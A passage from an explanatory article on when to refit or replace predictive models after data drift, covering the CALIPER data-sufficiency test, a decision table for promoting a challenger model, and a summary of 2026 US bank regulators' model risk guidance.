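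Dasari also found that slow installation can quietly halve the number of refits. When refits were scheduled every 500 steps but each took 520, the system skipped every other one. A forward trial can have the same effect if a team waits for it to end before training a new challenger.

After a sudden change, a team also has to decide how much new data to collect before refitting. *When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes a test called CALIPER for data such as sensor readings. After a drift alarm, CALIPER repeatedly predicts the next reading from similar earlier ones, gradually giving closer matches more weight. The refit can begin if the predictions never get worse as that weight increases and there are enough close matches.

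The right amount of data varied a lot between datasets. Among the fixed sizes tested, 512 readings worked best for a small neural network on data from a simulated chemical plant, but worst for the same kind of network on recordings of human movement. CALIPER usually came close to the best fixed size. On the movement data, its squared error was about 7, compared with 413 for continual updating of the small network. That differs from Dasari's result, probably because Dasari's linear model was much easier to update safely.

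CALIPER depends on similar readings having similar successors, so it would be of little use for separate parcels. It also doesn't compare the refit with the incumbent.

### Choosing an action

The parcel company can now choose between four actions, using its combined evidence from the replays and the trial:

| Evidence | Action |
|---|---|
| The 80% range for the challenger's advantage lies above the margin | Promote the challenger |
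| The range lies below the margin | Keep the incumbent |
| The incumbent, once recalibrated, does about as well as the challenger | Recalibrate the incumbent |
| The range includes the margin, and the incumbent still works acceptably | Extend the trial |

The team should test recalibrating the incumbent first, because recalibration usually takes less work and is easier to reverse than a replacement. It fits the correction on outcomes from before the trial, then scores the corrected incumbent on the trial weeks. If recalibration lowers the incumbent's loss by 0.003, it eliminates the challenger's entire advantage in the trial.

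The 80% level is also a choice. A 95% range for the combined evidence would run from about 0.0002 to 0.0054, and the company would have to extend the trial. A hospital might reasonably insist on the 95% level, but a company whose current model is already failing should accept weaker evidence.

### What US bank regulators recommend

Banks have faced similar decisions about credit and risk models for decades. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

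The guidance says validation generally takes place before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before it is validated, the bank should consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Testing may include out-of-time tests, which use data from a different period than the training data.

The regulators recommend comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes after release and monitoring whether changes in clients, products or markets have affected its performance. If performance differs meaningfully from expectations, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. The regulators also want experts who have enough independence and standing to question the model and get it changed.

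The guidance doesn't call for a forward trial against the incumbent or specify how much evidence justifies a replacement. A bank could follow it closely and still install a challenger that passed an out-of-time test but would do worse than the incumbent next year. The parcel company's procedure would fit within the guidance, but a forward trial of a loan model could take years. For such models, replays of past release dates may be the best evidence available in time for the decision.

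The guidance covers ordinary statistical models and other AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, has a separate framework for bank examiners that covers what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents. That framework has sections on performance monitoring and testing.
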